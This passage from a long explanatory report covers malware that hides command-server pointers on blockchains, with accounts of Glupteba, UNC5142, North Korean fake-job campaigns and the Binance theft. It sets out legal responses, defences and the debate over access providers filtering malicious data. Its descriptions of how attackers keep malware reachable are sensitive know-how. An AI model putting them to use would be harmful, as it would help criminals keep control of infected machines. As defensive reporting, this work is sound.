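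After 29 December, the updates stopped for five months. Nozomi Networks believes that Google's action cut the campaign short. The December entries are all still on the blockchain, but they did not keep the campaign going. The ledger doesn't show how many infected devices found the new servers or how long the servers lasted. The backup probably didn't restore the operators' control, since they took until June 2022 to build what Nozomi calls a new campaign "from scratch".

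#### A smaller botnet or a bigger one?

Google and Nozomi Networks differed on how much Google's lawsuit had hurt Glupteba. Google's *A ruling in our legal case against the Glupteba botnet* reports that the number of infected machines fell by 78% in a year, although the operators had resumed activity on some devices and on non-Google platforms. Nozomi thought the lawsuit had most likely not seriously harmed Glupteba, and described the 2022 campaign as much larger than the previous one. It listed 17 Bitcoin addresses for the 2022 campaign, compared with four in late 2021, and found ten times as many Tor servers.

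Google counted infected machines, while Nozomi counted the operators' accounts, servers and malware samples. An operator who has just lost most of a botnet has good reason to set up more backups, so the first count can easily fall while the second rises. Google's figure is closer to what matters to victims. If the botnet started with a million machines, about 220,000 were still infected, which is still a large botnet. Google also had an interest in showing that its action had worked, and it may have been less able to detect infections on devices that don't use its services.

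Glupteba survived the disruption, and Unit 42 found it in a widespread campaign in 2023 that reached organisations in at least 11 countries, including Brazil, Italy and South Korea. Google had correctly warned in its complaint that nobody could eradicate the botnet completely without "neutralizing its blockchain-based infrastructure". The disruption was still worth doing if it removed close to 78% of the infections.

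#### What the court could do

A US judge can order an American registrar to suspend a domain or an American host to disconnect a server, because both are within the court's reach. The defendants in Google's case were in Russia, so Judge Cote could penalise them for their conduct in the case but could not make them hand over a working key. In November 2022 she entered a default judgment against them and ordered them and their US lawyer to pay Google's legal fees. The lawyer asked her to reconsider.

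By then Google had dropped its claim for damages and wanted only an order to stop the botnet's operations. The defendants insisted they were doing nothing criminal but resisted a permanent ban on unlawful activity. Judge Cote noted they couldn't explain what problem such a ban would cause them. Google argued that publicly naming the operators would make other criminals less willing to do business with them, an effect that doesn't depend on the blockchain.

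Police can arrest an operator, search a home and seize a computer with the keys on it, which Google could not do in its civil case. But these powers work only where the local police are willing to act, so they are of little use against a group that works for its own government. North Korean police, for example, would not arrest the person with the keys to an operation run by their country's security services.

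### The ruling on immutable contracts

In November 2024 a US appeals court decided *Van Loon v. Treasury*, a case about smart contracts that nobody controls. It concerned Tornado Cash, a service that mixes many people's cryptocurrency to hide who sent what to whom, and did not involve malware. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which runs US sanctions, had blacklisted Tornado Cash, including its smart contracts, so Americans were forbidden to deal with it.

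Six users sued, arguing that OFAC's power under the relevant law extends only to property and that an immutable contract, one that nobody can change, isn't property. Morgan Lewis' *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC's Tornado Cash Sanctions* (2024) notes that they lost in the district court and that their case covered only the immutable contracts they had used, although Tornado Cash also had changeable ones.

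On 26 November 2024, the Fifth Circuit ruled for the users in *Van Loon v. TREA*. The judges reasoned that property has to be something a person can own. Even OFAC's own definition consisted of ownable things, from mortgages to merchandise, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation. Tornado Cash's developers had permanently given up control of the contracts, and nobody could stop anyone else from using them. According to Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025), the appeals court rejected the district court's comparison of the contracts to vending machines because a vending machine has an owner.

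The Treasury did not take the case further. It removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list on 21 March 2025 and informed the district court (U.S. Department of the Treasury, *Notice*, 2025). The department described the removal as a use of its discretion in view of "novel legal and policy issues", without conceding that the judges were right.

#### What it means for malicious contracts

The court decided only the limits of one sanctions power over one kind of smart contract. It did not rule that smart contracts are beyond the law, and its decision binds only the federal courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. According to the DeFi Education Fund, an industry lobbying group, it had still not been definitively settled whether the changeable Tornado Cash contracts were property, or whether Tornado Cash was an entity that OFAC could sanction.

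In most of the malicious contracts described in these campaigns, attackers can still change the data while preventing anyone else from doing so. This control distinguishes the contracts from Tornado Cash's in a way that mattered to the court. Law firm BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* suggests that the court's reasoning would not seem to apply where someone still has some control. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* warns honest developers that upgradable contracts built on the proxy pattern may fall under OFAC's authority. UNC5142 adapted the same pattern for its malware.

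An attacker might argue that the contract's code is permanent even if its data isn't, and that anyone can read it. No court has settled that question. *Van Loon* also did not address data in an ordinary Bitcoin transaction, which involves no contract of this kind.

Sanctions on a malicious contract wouldn't delete it in any case. Tornado Cash's contracts kept running while they were on the sanctions list. A listing might persuade American access providers to refuse requests for the contract's data, though it is also unclear whether answering such a request counts as dealing in someone's property. Providers can refuse without settling that question. In 2025, those that responded to a Google security team cut off a North Korean operation.

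## What defenders can still see and stop

Most of an attack that uses a blockchain happens off the chain, so defenders can interrupt it before or after the blockchain lookup. They can also study the updates that attackers leave on the ledger. Security companies and government agencies have published advice for every stage, but they give results for little of it. None of the reports compares infections at organisations that did and didn't adopt a given measure. The best evidence is a few cases in which a person or a program caught something malicious.

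### Job offers, code and websites

A developer who gets an unexpected job offer can check that the employer exists and that the recruiter works there. This check exposes someone impersonating a real company's recruiter. It works less well against UNC5342, which also invented companies and gave them websites and social media accounts. It is safer to open a coding test on a separate computer that has no passwords, wallets or work accounts. That takes time, and a candidate who wants the job may worry that it will make them seem difficult.

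Employers can't supervise their staff's job hunting, but they can limit the damage from a stolen password. In *Cyberattackers are running and EtherHiding* (Hurley, 2025), Evan Gordenker of Unit 42 recommends tight controls on any action that requires sensitive credentials. He warns that developers and IT staff sometimes log in to sensitive pages from personal machines, which usually lack the employer's security software.

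Reading code carefully has exposed this kind of malware in at least one reported case. *EtherHiding: The trojan in your toolchain*, from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, describes a developer who noticed an unfamiliar change in a private code repository. Someone had added malware to a settings file and used blank space to push it far out of view. The malware followed the same route through Tron, Aptos and BNB Smart Chain that Chainalysis described for UNC5342. The centre's detection rule is dated 30 December 2025, so attackers were using that route about nine months before the Chainalysis report.

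The attentive developer exposed the attack but apparently didn't prevent it, since the investigators also recovered malware from a compromised computer. They don't know how the attacker got the change into the repository. Reviewing every change takes programmers time, and this one would have been easy to miss.

The usual advice to website owners is to install updates promptly and remove software they don't need. This guards against a known method of attack, since UNC5142 broke into sites that ran outdated or vulnerable software. But an update can itself carry malware. Gadget Review's *WordPress Plugin Backdoor Hits 20K+ Sites in Supply Chain Attack* reports that someone acquired a developer's collection of WordPress plugins, which are add-ons for websites, and put a backdoor in an update. The backdoor lay dormant for eight months before the attackers used it on more than 20,000 sites.

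The backdoor in the WordPress plugins found its command server through an Ethereum smart contract, according to TechSpot's *Popular WordPress plugins backdoored after ownership change*. WordPress.org removed about 30 of the developer's plugins from its directory. It also forced a security update onto affected sites, but the update left malicious code in a configuration file. Site owners who installed every update on time would still have received the backdoor, because it came in an earlier update.

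### Google's browser policies

Kojusner and colleagues' recommendations are for companies that centrally manage their employees' copies of Chrome. Administrators can block downloads of dangerous file types, such as programs and installers, which the researchers call the most direct and effective way to stop the attack. They can also set Chrome to update in the background and tell employees that they will never have to update it by hand, so that employees recognize any request to do so as a scam.

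Google also recommends blocking known malicious sites, including blockchain node addresses that researchers have identified. Administrators can require the strongest setting of Safe Browsing, Google's service that warns people about phishing pages and malicious downloads.

These policies suit the 2023 fake-update campaign very well, but they suit later attacks less well. A rule about browser downloads doesn't stop a ClickFix command, which the victim runs outside the browser, and UNC5142 had already moved to ClickFix when Google published the advice in October 2025. UNC5342's coding tests contain source code, which a software company can hardly stop its developers from downloading. Kojusner and colleagues give no figures for infections prevented by the policies, which are features of Google's own product.

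Other advice covers what people do after reaching a bait page. Peterson Gutierrez of the security company Barracuda told Hurley that IT staff should make users aware of ClickFix. This is easy to teach because no genuine test of whether a visitor is human involves running a command. Andrew Northern of Censys, an internet intelligence company, suggests setting Windows to open JavaScript files in a text editor, so that someone who opens a malicious one by mistake sees harmless text. The setting does not affect scripts in a web page, because the browser runs those.

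### From the first sample to protection

Security software often recognises malware by a signature, a pattern that analysts take from a known copy. Analysts can't write a signature until they have a sample, which usually means somebody has already been infected.

In the Wordfence case, analysts had a sample by mid-June 2026. According to IntelFusions, Wordfence released a signature to its paying customers on 23 June. Users of the free version got it after the usual 30-day delay, on about 23 July. The malware tries to spread to neighbouring sites every three days, so it could make about ten attempts from each infected site during that delay.

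A week is fairly quick for Wordfence. Its *Backdoor Masquerading as Legitimate Plugin* describes a 2023 case in which an analyst wrote the signature the day after finding the sample. Testing took up to two weeks, and free users had to wait until 45 days after the discovery. In the case described in its *Rogue WordPress Plugin Conceals Multi-Tiered Credit Card Skimmers in Fake PNG Files* (2025), the company released four signatures between 6 and 19 days after a user sent in the malware.

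Testing is worth some delay, because a faulty signature could lead thousands of owners to delete harmless files. The extra 30 days are a commercial decision, since paying customers are already using the signature. These timelines exclude the period before discovery, when nobody had protection.

The 2026 signature seems to have coped with the malware's disguises, since Wordfence detected it under more than 4,000 filenames. Monarx, which also sells website security, describes closely matching malware in *The WordPress infection that rebuilds itself faster than you can delete it* (2026). Monarx argues that signature scanning alone struggles because the malware keeps its telltale text scrambled until it runs. Both companies could be right, since Wordfence's count excludes any copies it missed.

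#### Cleaning an infected site

Monarx counts nine mechanisms that can restore the malware and sets out an eight-step cleanup. The owner first has to take the site offline, or at least stop its server from making outgoing web connections. If someone deletes the main file while the site is still running, other copies of the malware put it back. The owner must also check every other WordPress site on the same server.

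According to Monarx, the malware can leave a script in an administrator's browser that captures passwords and reinstalls the malware when the administrator next opens the site's control panel. A fully cleaned server can then be infected again within hours, so every administrator has to remove the script from every device they used to log in. IntelFusions also advises owners to look for the intruder's hidden account directly in the site's database and to change every administrator's password.

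This is a lot of work for the owner of a small website. Monarx sells a service that does it, and rates its own software as more than 99.99% effective but doesn't describe a test that supports the figure. Its account of why cleanups fail is better supported, because it draws on cases its staff handled. In one of them, a file manager reported that it had removed a malicious file that was still on the disk, and the whole infection started again.

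### On the device and the network

Malware that uses a blockchain dead drop has to send a request to an access provider. In a dentist's office, no other program is likely to do this, so a single request is a good reason to examine the computer. At a cryptocurrency exchange, wallets, trading systems and developers' tools send such requests all day, so one more from an infected laptop would attract little attention.

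Northern, like Nozomi Networks, advises companies with no need for blockchains to block the access providers altogether. Detection.FYI's *Potential Etherhiding C2 via Blockchain Connection*, which reproduces guidance from the security company Elastic, similarly recommends blocking blockchain services that a business doesn't need. Someone has to keep the list of providers up to date, though, and malware can use one that isn't on it. Blocking is harder for web hosts because some of their customers' sites use Ethereum legitimately. IntelFusions considers it unrealistic for most hosts.

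Companies that can't block the traffic have to sort through it. *Blockchain dead drop resolvers explained*, from the network security vendor Netskope, warns that alerts based only on a request's destination produce too many false alarms, because malware uses the same services as wallets. Netskope recommends checking which program made the request. A wallet app has an obvious reason to read a blockchain, while a general-purpose scripting program on an office computer usually doesn't. RuleHound's *Potential Etherhiding C2 via Blockchain Connection* summarises a detection rule along these lines that Elastic published for Macs.

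Netskope goes too far in treating browser requests as harmless. ClearFake's scripts made their requests from the visitor's browser, and KREMLIN is a browser extension. The check works best against malware that is already running as a separate program, such as UNC5342's. It would also raise false alarms at a crypto company, where developers write their own scripts to read blockchains. Netskope doesn't say how much its method has caught or how often it was wrong.

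Raghuprasad also recommends moving from fixed lists of bad domains to watching for unusual blockchain requests and examining devices' memory. This requires monitoring software on every device and staff who can interpret its findings, which many small companies don't have.

In April 2026, device monitoring at a Ukrainian government organisation raised an alert when a program started in an unusual way, and the alert led Talos to ClearFake, according to SiliconANGLE. A defender could have spotted the unusual start without knowing anything about blockchains.

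VPN Central's *EtherRAT uses Ethereum to hide malware infrastructure and keep attacks alive* reports that the security company eSentire detected a backdoor called EtherRAT at a retail business in March 2026. EtherRAT finds its command server through Ethereum and disguises its other traffic as ordinary requests for web content. The blockchain requests should still stand out on a retailer's network, because the disguise covers only the other traffic.

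Attackers may also try to turn off the monitoring. OffSeq's *We've got one word for it, and it's usually the wrong one*, a machine-written summary of a Talos newsletter, reports that some of the malware in the Ukrainian case tried to shut down the device's security software. The security team would still have any alerts it had already received, so the earliest signs on a device are especially valuable.

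### On the ledger

The permanence that protects a dead drop also preserves evidence. Chainalysis advises defenders to follow the operators' wallets, contracts, funding and update history. This can connect campaigns that seem unrelated when defenders look only at their domains and servers.

Once investigators have found a contract, they can use the ledger to see which account created it and search that account's history for other contracts. They can then check who sent the account the coins for its fees, and whether the same sender funded other suspicious accounts. Google connected UNC5142's two sets of contracts this way.

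A more recent example is the version of ClearFake described in Trend Micro's *Smart Contracts for C&C*. The attackers used BNB Smart Chain's testnet, a copy of the network where developers test programs. OffSeq's summary of the same research, also titled *Smart Contracts for C&C*, reports that four contracts led back to a single wallet, which suggested a long-running operation.

Writing to the testnet cost the attackers nothing, which also makes it harder for investigators to trace their funding. Testnet coins have no market value and developers can usually get them free, so there may be no purchase to trace. The contracts still had a common creator, but investigators may be unable to follow the money any further.

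Trend Micro found that the same attackers recorded each successful infection on the blockchain as it happened. Investigators could therefore count infections, which the ledger doesn't normally allow. The count is only as accurate as the attackers' own record, and other groups have no need to keep such a record.

Defenders can also use the ledger during a campaign by watching a known dead drop, reading each new pointer when the attackers post it, and adding the server to a blocklist. The North Korean wallet that sent 2,655 transactions changed its pointer only four times in 90 days, so defenders would have had to block four new addresses. Some infected devices might still reach a new server before the block took effect. A company benefits only if its security supplier is watching the dead drop.

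Chainalysis sells the kind of tracing it recommends, but others, including Google and Trend Micro, have also reported results from such tracing. Those results are discoveries about attackers and don't show how many infections the tracing prevented.

#### From an account to a person

This tracing doesn't reveal a name by itself. To get a name, investigators have to find where the account dealt with a business that checks its customers' identities, such as an exchange. Fortune's *Criminals prefer cash to crypto, new report finds* (2024) argues that identity checks and anti-money-laundering rules make it easier to put names to blockchain transactions.

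Those names are in the exchange's private records, so investigators need its cooperation or a legal order. An exchange in another country may refuse. Even if it provides a name, that name may belong to someone whose documents the attackers bought or stole.

Sending coins to an attacker's wallet doesn't prove that the sender took part in the attack, and an attacker could pay an unrelated group's account to create a false connection. Investigators therefore also need evidence from outside the ledger, as in the suspected Iranian case.

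## What it means for the crypto industry

A crypto company can be a target of these attackers, an unwilling host for their data and a source of evidence against them. Thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance in October 2026, ClearFake's scripts had read BNB Smart Chain through the exchange's servers, and its customer records could identify the person behind an attacker's account.

### Developers and wallet holders

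A developer at a crypto company may have two kinds of key that a thief would want. Anyone who copies the key to a personal wallet can spend its coins, and no bank can reverse the payment. A deployment key lets its holder publish a project's smart contracts and sometimes change them, which can allow a thief to take customers' money.

UNC5342's malware looked for popular wallets such as MetaMask and Phantom. Kojusner and colleagues say the campaign has led to "numerous cryptocurrency heists". This is the clearest public link between dead drops and stolen coins. They don't say how many thefts there were or how much the group took.

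On 17 November 2026, the blockchain security company CertiK warned of a threat to deployment keys. EconoTimes' *CertiK Links Hidden Hardhat Loader to PolinRider Campaign* (2026) reports that someone had hidden a small malicious program in the settings of a project that used Hardhat, a tool for building and testing smart contracts. Hardhat loads the settings whenever a developer runs an ordinary test, so the program could start without anyone publishing a contract.

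The attackers stored only a server's address on the Ethereum blockchain. The program read the address from transactions and then downloaded its scripts from that server. The attackers could direct the program to a new server by making another transaction, without changing the project's files again.

The downloaded scripts could have reached deployment keys and other credentials that the project loaded for its tests. CertiK did not confirm that they had stolen any. It said investigators would need evidence from affected computers or network traffic to determine which scripts ran and what they accessed. CertiK did not name the project or estimate how many developers had used it.

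CertiK linked the program to a campaign called PolinRider, partly because both got their pointers from the same Ethereum address. The match is strong evidence if only the attackers can post from that address. It would be much weaker if anybody could send data to the address, as with the famous Bitcoin address in the Iranian case.

Many crypto projects pay outside firms to audit their smart contracts before customers trust them with money. An audit limited to the contract's own code would have missed this program, because it was in the settings for a development tool. EconoTimes also mentions a warning from the security firm SlowMist about harmful code in the settings of another project, sol-live. EconoTimes doesn't report that this harmful code used a blockchain, and attackers can target developers this way without one.

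#### How the thieves reached Binance

Binance stopped 57 attempts by North Korean attackers to break into the company in 2026 up to early November, more than one a week. *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) lists fake job offers, malware posing as developers' tools, altered browser extensions and malicious video-call software among the methods.

The successful attack in June began when an engineer who worked on Binance's wallets downloaded a tampered tool that posed as an AI coding tool. Binance detected the malware, replaced his computer and reset his passwords, but the attackers still knew what his job was and whom he worked with.

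They then approached a colleague who was looking for a new job. In *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, Constantin (2026) describes a message from a supposed project director at a company that didn't exist, then several interviews, including a video call with its supposed chief executive. Binance's security software missed the malware in the coding test that followed.

On 20 October, the attackers used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the systems of two wallet developers. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to make Binance's systems approve the transfers. They emptied five wallets of 233 million XRP, a cryptocurrency, within four minutes, then moved on to bitcoin and other coins.

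The theft is not known to have involved a dead drop, but it shows how much one developer's computer can be worth to an attacker.

### How much money is involved

Bloomberg's story about the 440% increase also mentions a rise of roughly 150% in the number of crypto hacks. TRM Labs' *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High as Losses Fall* (2026), the source of that second figure, counted 207 hacks in the first half of 2026, up from 83 a year earlier, and attributes most of the rise to exploits of smart contracts. A reader of the version of Bloomberg's story in Claims Journal could easily connect the rise to the 440% increase instead.

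In a smart-contract exploit, an attacker finds a weakness in an honest project's contract and uses it to steal the project's money. A dead drop doesn't need such a weakness, because the attackers use their own contract or an ordinary transaction. TRM classified 125 of the 207 hacks as smart-contract exploits.

The number of hacks rose, but the amount stolen fell from $2.3 billion to $972 million. The median hack cost about $219,000. Two thefts in April, from the crypto platforms Drift and KelpDAO, accounted for $577 million, or 59% of the total. TRM Labs attributes both to North Korea.

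Dead drops are more likely to have played a part in what TRM calls infrastructure and operational compromises, in which attackers steal keys or take over the systems that approve payments. Malware on an employee's computer can lead to such a theft, and a dead drop can keep that malware connected to its operators. These compromises made up about 15% of the hacks (roughly 31) but 76% of the losses (about $740 million). However, no published report attributes any share of the hacks or losses to dead drops, and Chainalysis hasn't tracked losses from them.

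TRM's total also excludes phishing, fraud and social engineering, so it may not include personal savings that a developer loses after a fake interview. Basis Desk's figure for North Korea's job-offer scheme was $14.3 million over 18 months, an average of about $4.8 million per half-year. That is less than 1% of the $643 million that TRM attributes to North Korea for the first half of 2026. Only some of the job-offer attacks are known to have used dead drops, so on these figures the direct losses look small. A single theft could change that. The Binance attack, in which a fake interview was one step, cost more than 400 times the 18-month total.

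The number of hacks depends heavily on what each firm counts as one. Blockaid, another security company, counted 212 incidents and more than $1.1 billion in losses in the first half of the year, according to The Defiant's *Crypto Hacks Hit Record 212 Incidents in H1 2026* (2026). That is close to TRM's count. But a tally in EconoTimes' *Third-Quarter Crypto Security Losses Rise 56.2% in One Tally* (2026) puts the second quarter alone at 222 incidents, when TRM counted 123.

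For the third quarter, the same tally lists 268 incidents and $1.28 billion in losses, while a separate estimate lists 107 incidents and $1.18 billion. The loss totals are fairly close because a few big thefts, which everyone notices, account for most of the money. Any estimate of the percentage of hacks that involved a dead drop would depend heavily on which list of hacks it used.

### Few public responses from the networks

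The organizations behind the networks that carry the data have said little about it publicly. Their most specific response is BNB Smart Chain's 2023 statement about blacklisting ClearFake's addresses. Press accounts of the Chainalysis report quote nobody from BNB Chain, Tron, Polygon or an access provider, although Udinmwen's article names Bitcoin, BNB Chain and Polygon as places where hackers have left their data. The companies may be acting privately, as some did when Google contacted them in 2025.

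No regulator appears to have issued a rule or formal guidance on malicious data stored on a blockchain. US agencies have done much more about stolen money. In *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026), Greig reports that the FBI, the Secret Service and the tax authority's investigators published addresses the thieves used and urged exchanges, DeFi companies and other technical operators to block transactions connected with those addresses.

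That was a request rather than an order. The FBI had made a similar request after thieves took $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. That earlier request named RPC node operators, the companies that run access providers' servers, so the US government has already asked access providers to refuse some of an attacker's traffic. But it was about moving stolen coins, and a device that collects data from a dead drop doesn't move any coins.

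### Freezing coins and freezing data

The crypto industry can act quickly when a company has the power to intervene, as it did after the Binance theft. Chainalysis' *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026) reports that money began leaving the exchange at about 4:20 p.m. Eastern time on 29 October and that the first freezes came by 5:14 p.m.

The companies could freeze only some of the stolen coins, because nobody can freeze bitcoin or ether, the currency of Ethereum. But billions of dollars of the stolen money were in stablecoins, which a company issues and promises to exchange for ordinary money, usually dollars. The issuers of the two largest stablecoins, USDT and USDC, can stop a particular account from moving its coins.

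The thieves knew that their stablecoins could be frozen, so they hurried to get rid of them. In nearly 20 minutes they exchanged $325 million of them for $285 million in ether, which nobody could freeze, losing $40 million, or 12%. By 3 November, companies had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, or 45% of everything stolen, according to Constantin. TRM Labs had earlier estimated that $2.7 billion was frozen and about $2.4 billion was still in the attackers' hands.

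A stablecoin's issuer can freeze coins because it built that power into the stablecoin's smart contract and kept the keys, but the keys to a malicious contract belong to the attackers. Freezing stops a thief from spending stolen coins and leaves them recorded on the ledger. The equivalent for a dead drop would be making its data unreadable everywhere, which no company can do.

Freezing the attackers' money would do little to stop a dead drop. It might prevent them from paying for the next update, but infected devices could still read the existing data for free. Attackers also pay Ethereum's fees in ether, which nobody can freeze.

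The thefts are also easier to notice than malicious writes. Large transfers alerted Binance within minutes, though Greig reports that it then lost time working out special procedures for revoking access. A malicious write may cost about a dollar and look like any other small transaction. Devices may have been reading the data for months before an analyst recognises the write as malicious.

### Neutral infrastructure or a duty to filter

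Even companies that can intervene disagree about when they should. Kubinec (2026) reports in *Tether extends $127.5 million in funding to crypto platform Drift* that after the Drift theft in April 2026, critics attacked Circle, which issues USDC, for not freezing the stolen funds. Tether, which provided the funding, issues the rival coin USDT.

US law doesn't settle this disagreement. The GENIUS Act requires stablecoin issuers to be able to freeze coins when the law demands it, but it doesn't require them to respond to a hack in progress without a court order, according to BlockEden.xyz (2026), a blog post by a company that sells access to blockchains. The post, which is critical of Circle, also notes that the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, wants issuers to be more proactive.

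With dead drops, access providers face a similar choice between answering every valid request and refusing requests for data they know is malicious.

#### The case for neutrality

A provider that answers every request doesn't have to decide what anyone's data is for. This is hard to judge, because a short piece of encrypted data could be a pointer for malware or part of a game. Making that judgment would also give providers a power over users that public blockchains are supposed to make unnecessary. Chainalysis describes these networks as "censorship resistant databases", and many people use them because they resist censorship.

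Providers have already made mistakes with this power. In March 2022 Infura, the access provider behind the MetaMask wallet, accidentally cut off users in Venezuela while changing its settings to comply with new sanctions. That August, Infura and Alchemy, another large provider, blocked requests connected with Tornado Cash because of sanctions that users later challenged successfully in *Van Loon*.

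Filtering may also penalise providers that handle abuse reports. They have to pay staff to read the reports and lawyers to deal with complaints, while providers that ignore reports avoid those costs and may keep the attackers' traffic.

#### The case for filtering

The opposing argument starts with the difference between a blockchain and the companies that provide access to it. Kojusner and colleagues describe the attackers as using "permissioned services to interact with permissionless blockchains". Anyone can write to BNB Smart Chain without permission, but a company that answers requests on its own servers can choose its customers without censoring the blockchain.

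Web hosts and domain registrars are in much the same position. They don't inspect everything their customers publish, but they act on abuse reports. A provider that ignores a documented malware report expects more freedom than web hosts usually have.

Raghuprasad cites domain fronting as an example of an attack method that infrastructure companies closed off. Malware using it appeared to connect to a reputable website while its traffic went to an attacker's server on the same content delivery network. Large cloud providers and network carriers mostly ended the practice by requiring the visible and hidden destinations to match. The change also hurt honest users, because the messaging app Signal had used domain fronting to get around censorship.

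Cloud providers could apply one rule to all traffic because the mismatch revealed domain fronting. A request to a dead drop has no such mismatch, so an access provider needs somebody to tell it which contract is malicious.

Filtering is also in the industry's own interest. Raghuprasad advises security teams to treat blockchain infrastructure as an active threat channel. If many companies respond by blocking access providers completely, employees' wallets and other legitimate applications will stop working on company networks. The larger blockchains have far more honest users than Namecoin had, but many offices have no business need for those blockchains.

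#### Acting on reports

The best arguments for neutrality apply to a duty to screen everything. They are much weaker when a security team sends a provider the address of one contract and a copy of the malware that reads it. The provider then has evidence to check, and refusing to serve that contract's data affects hardly anyone else. A duty to act on such reports within a fixed time seems reasonable, as long as the contract's owner can appeal and the provider has to correct mistakes.

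Some providers are in countries that wouldn't enforce such a duty. Where it was enforced, unresponsive companies would lose their advantage over responsible ones, and attackers would have fewer dependable services to choose from.

Providers could also help identify victims. Once a provider knows a contract is malicious, its records may show which network addresses have been requesting the data, much as sinkholing would. The provider would need to save those records before it blocked the requests, and privacy law might limit whom it could tell.

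### The accounts that pay for the writes

Every malicious write to a blockchain requires a payment, which exchanges and analytics firms can try to trace. In one respect, this should be easier than tracing stolen money. The Binance thieves used about 12,000 wallets on 11 blockchains and moved funds to a new wallet every 25 seconds, according to figures from the analytics firm Elliptic, reported by Greig. The operators of a dead drop can't change its location so freely, because infected devices have to know where to look. The account that controls a contract also has to stay the same, unless the attackers have arranged a way to transfer control.

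The payments are harder to spot because they are small. Exchanges look for customers who send or receive stolen money, and a withdrawal of $66, the amount UNC5142 put into its main account, wouldn't normally attract attention. An analyst usually has to find the dead drop and then work backwards to the payment.

The crypto industry already has channels for sharing alerts about malicious addresses. One is TRM Labs' Beacon Network, whose more than 70 members include large exchanges and DeFi projects. TRM says its own network cuts the response time for a malicious address from days to minutes. The network is meant to catch stolen funds, but members could use the same kind of alert to flag an account that pays to write malicious code to a blockchain. Access providers would also have to receive the alerts, because they are the ones who can refuse to serve the data.

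An exchange that recognises one of these accounts can close it, which stops the attackers from buying more coins there but also warns them. Or it can keep the account open while police seek the customer's records and watch for further payments. Updates are so cheap that the attackers may already have enough coins for months, so closing the account immediately might achieve little.

Investigators sometimes cannot trace the money to an exchange. Chainalysis found, for example, that the Binance thieves had funded one of their working wallets through the mixing service Tornado Cash.
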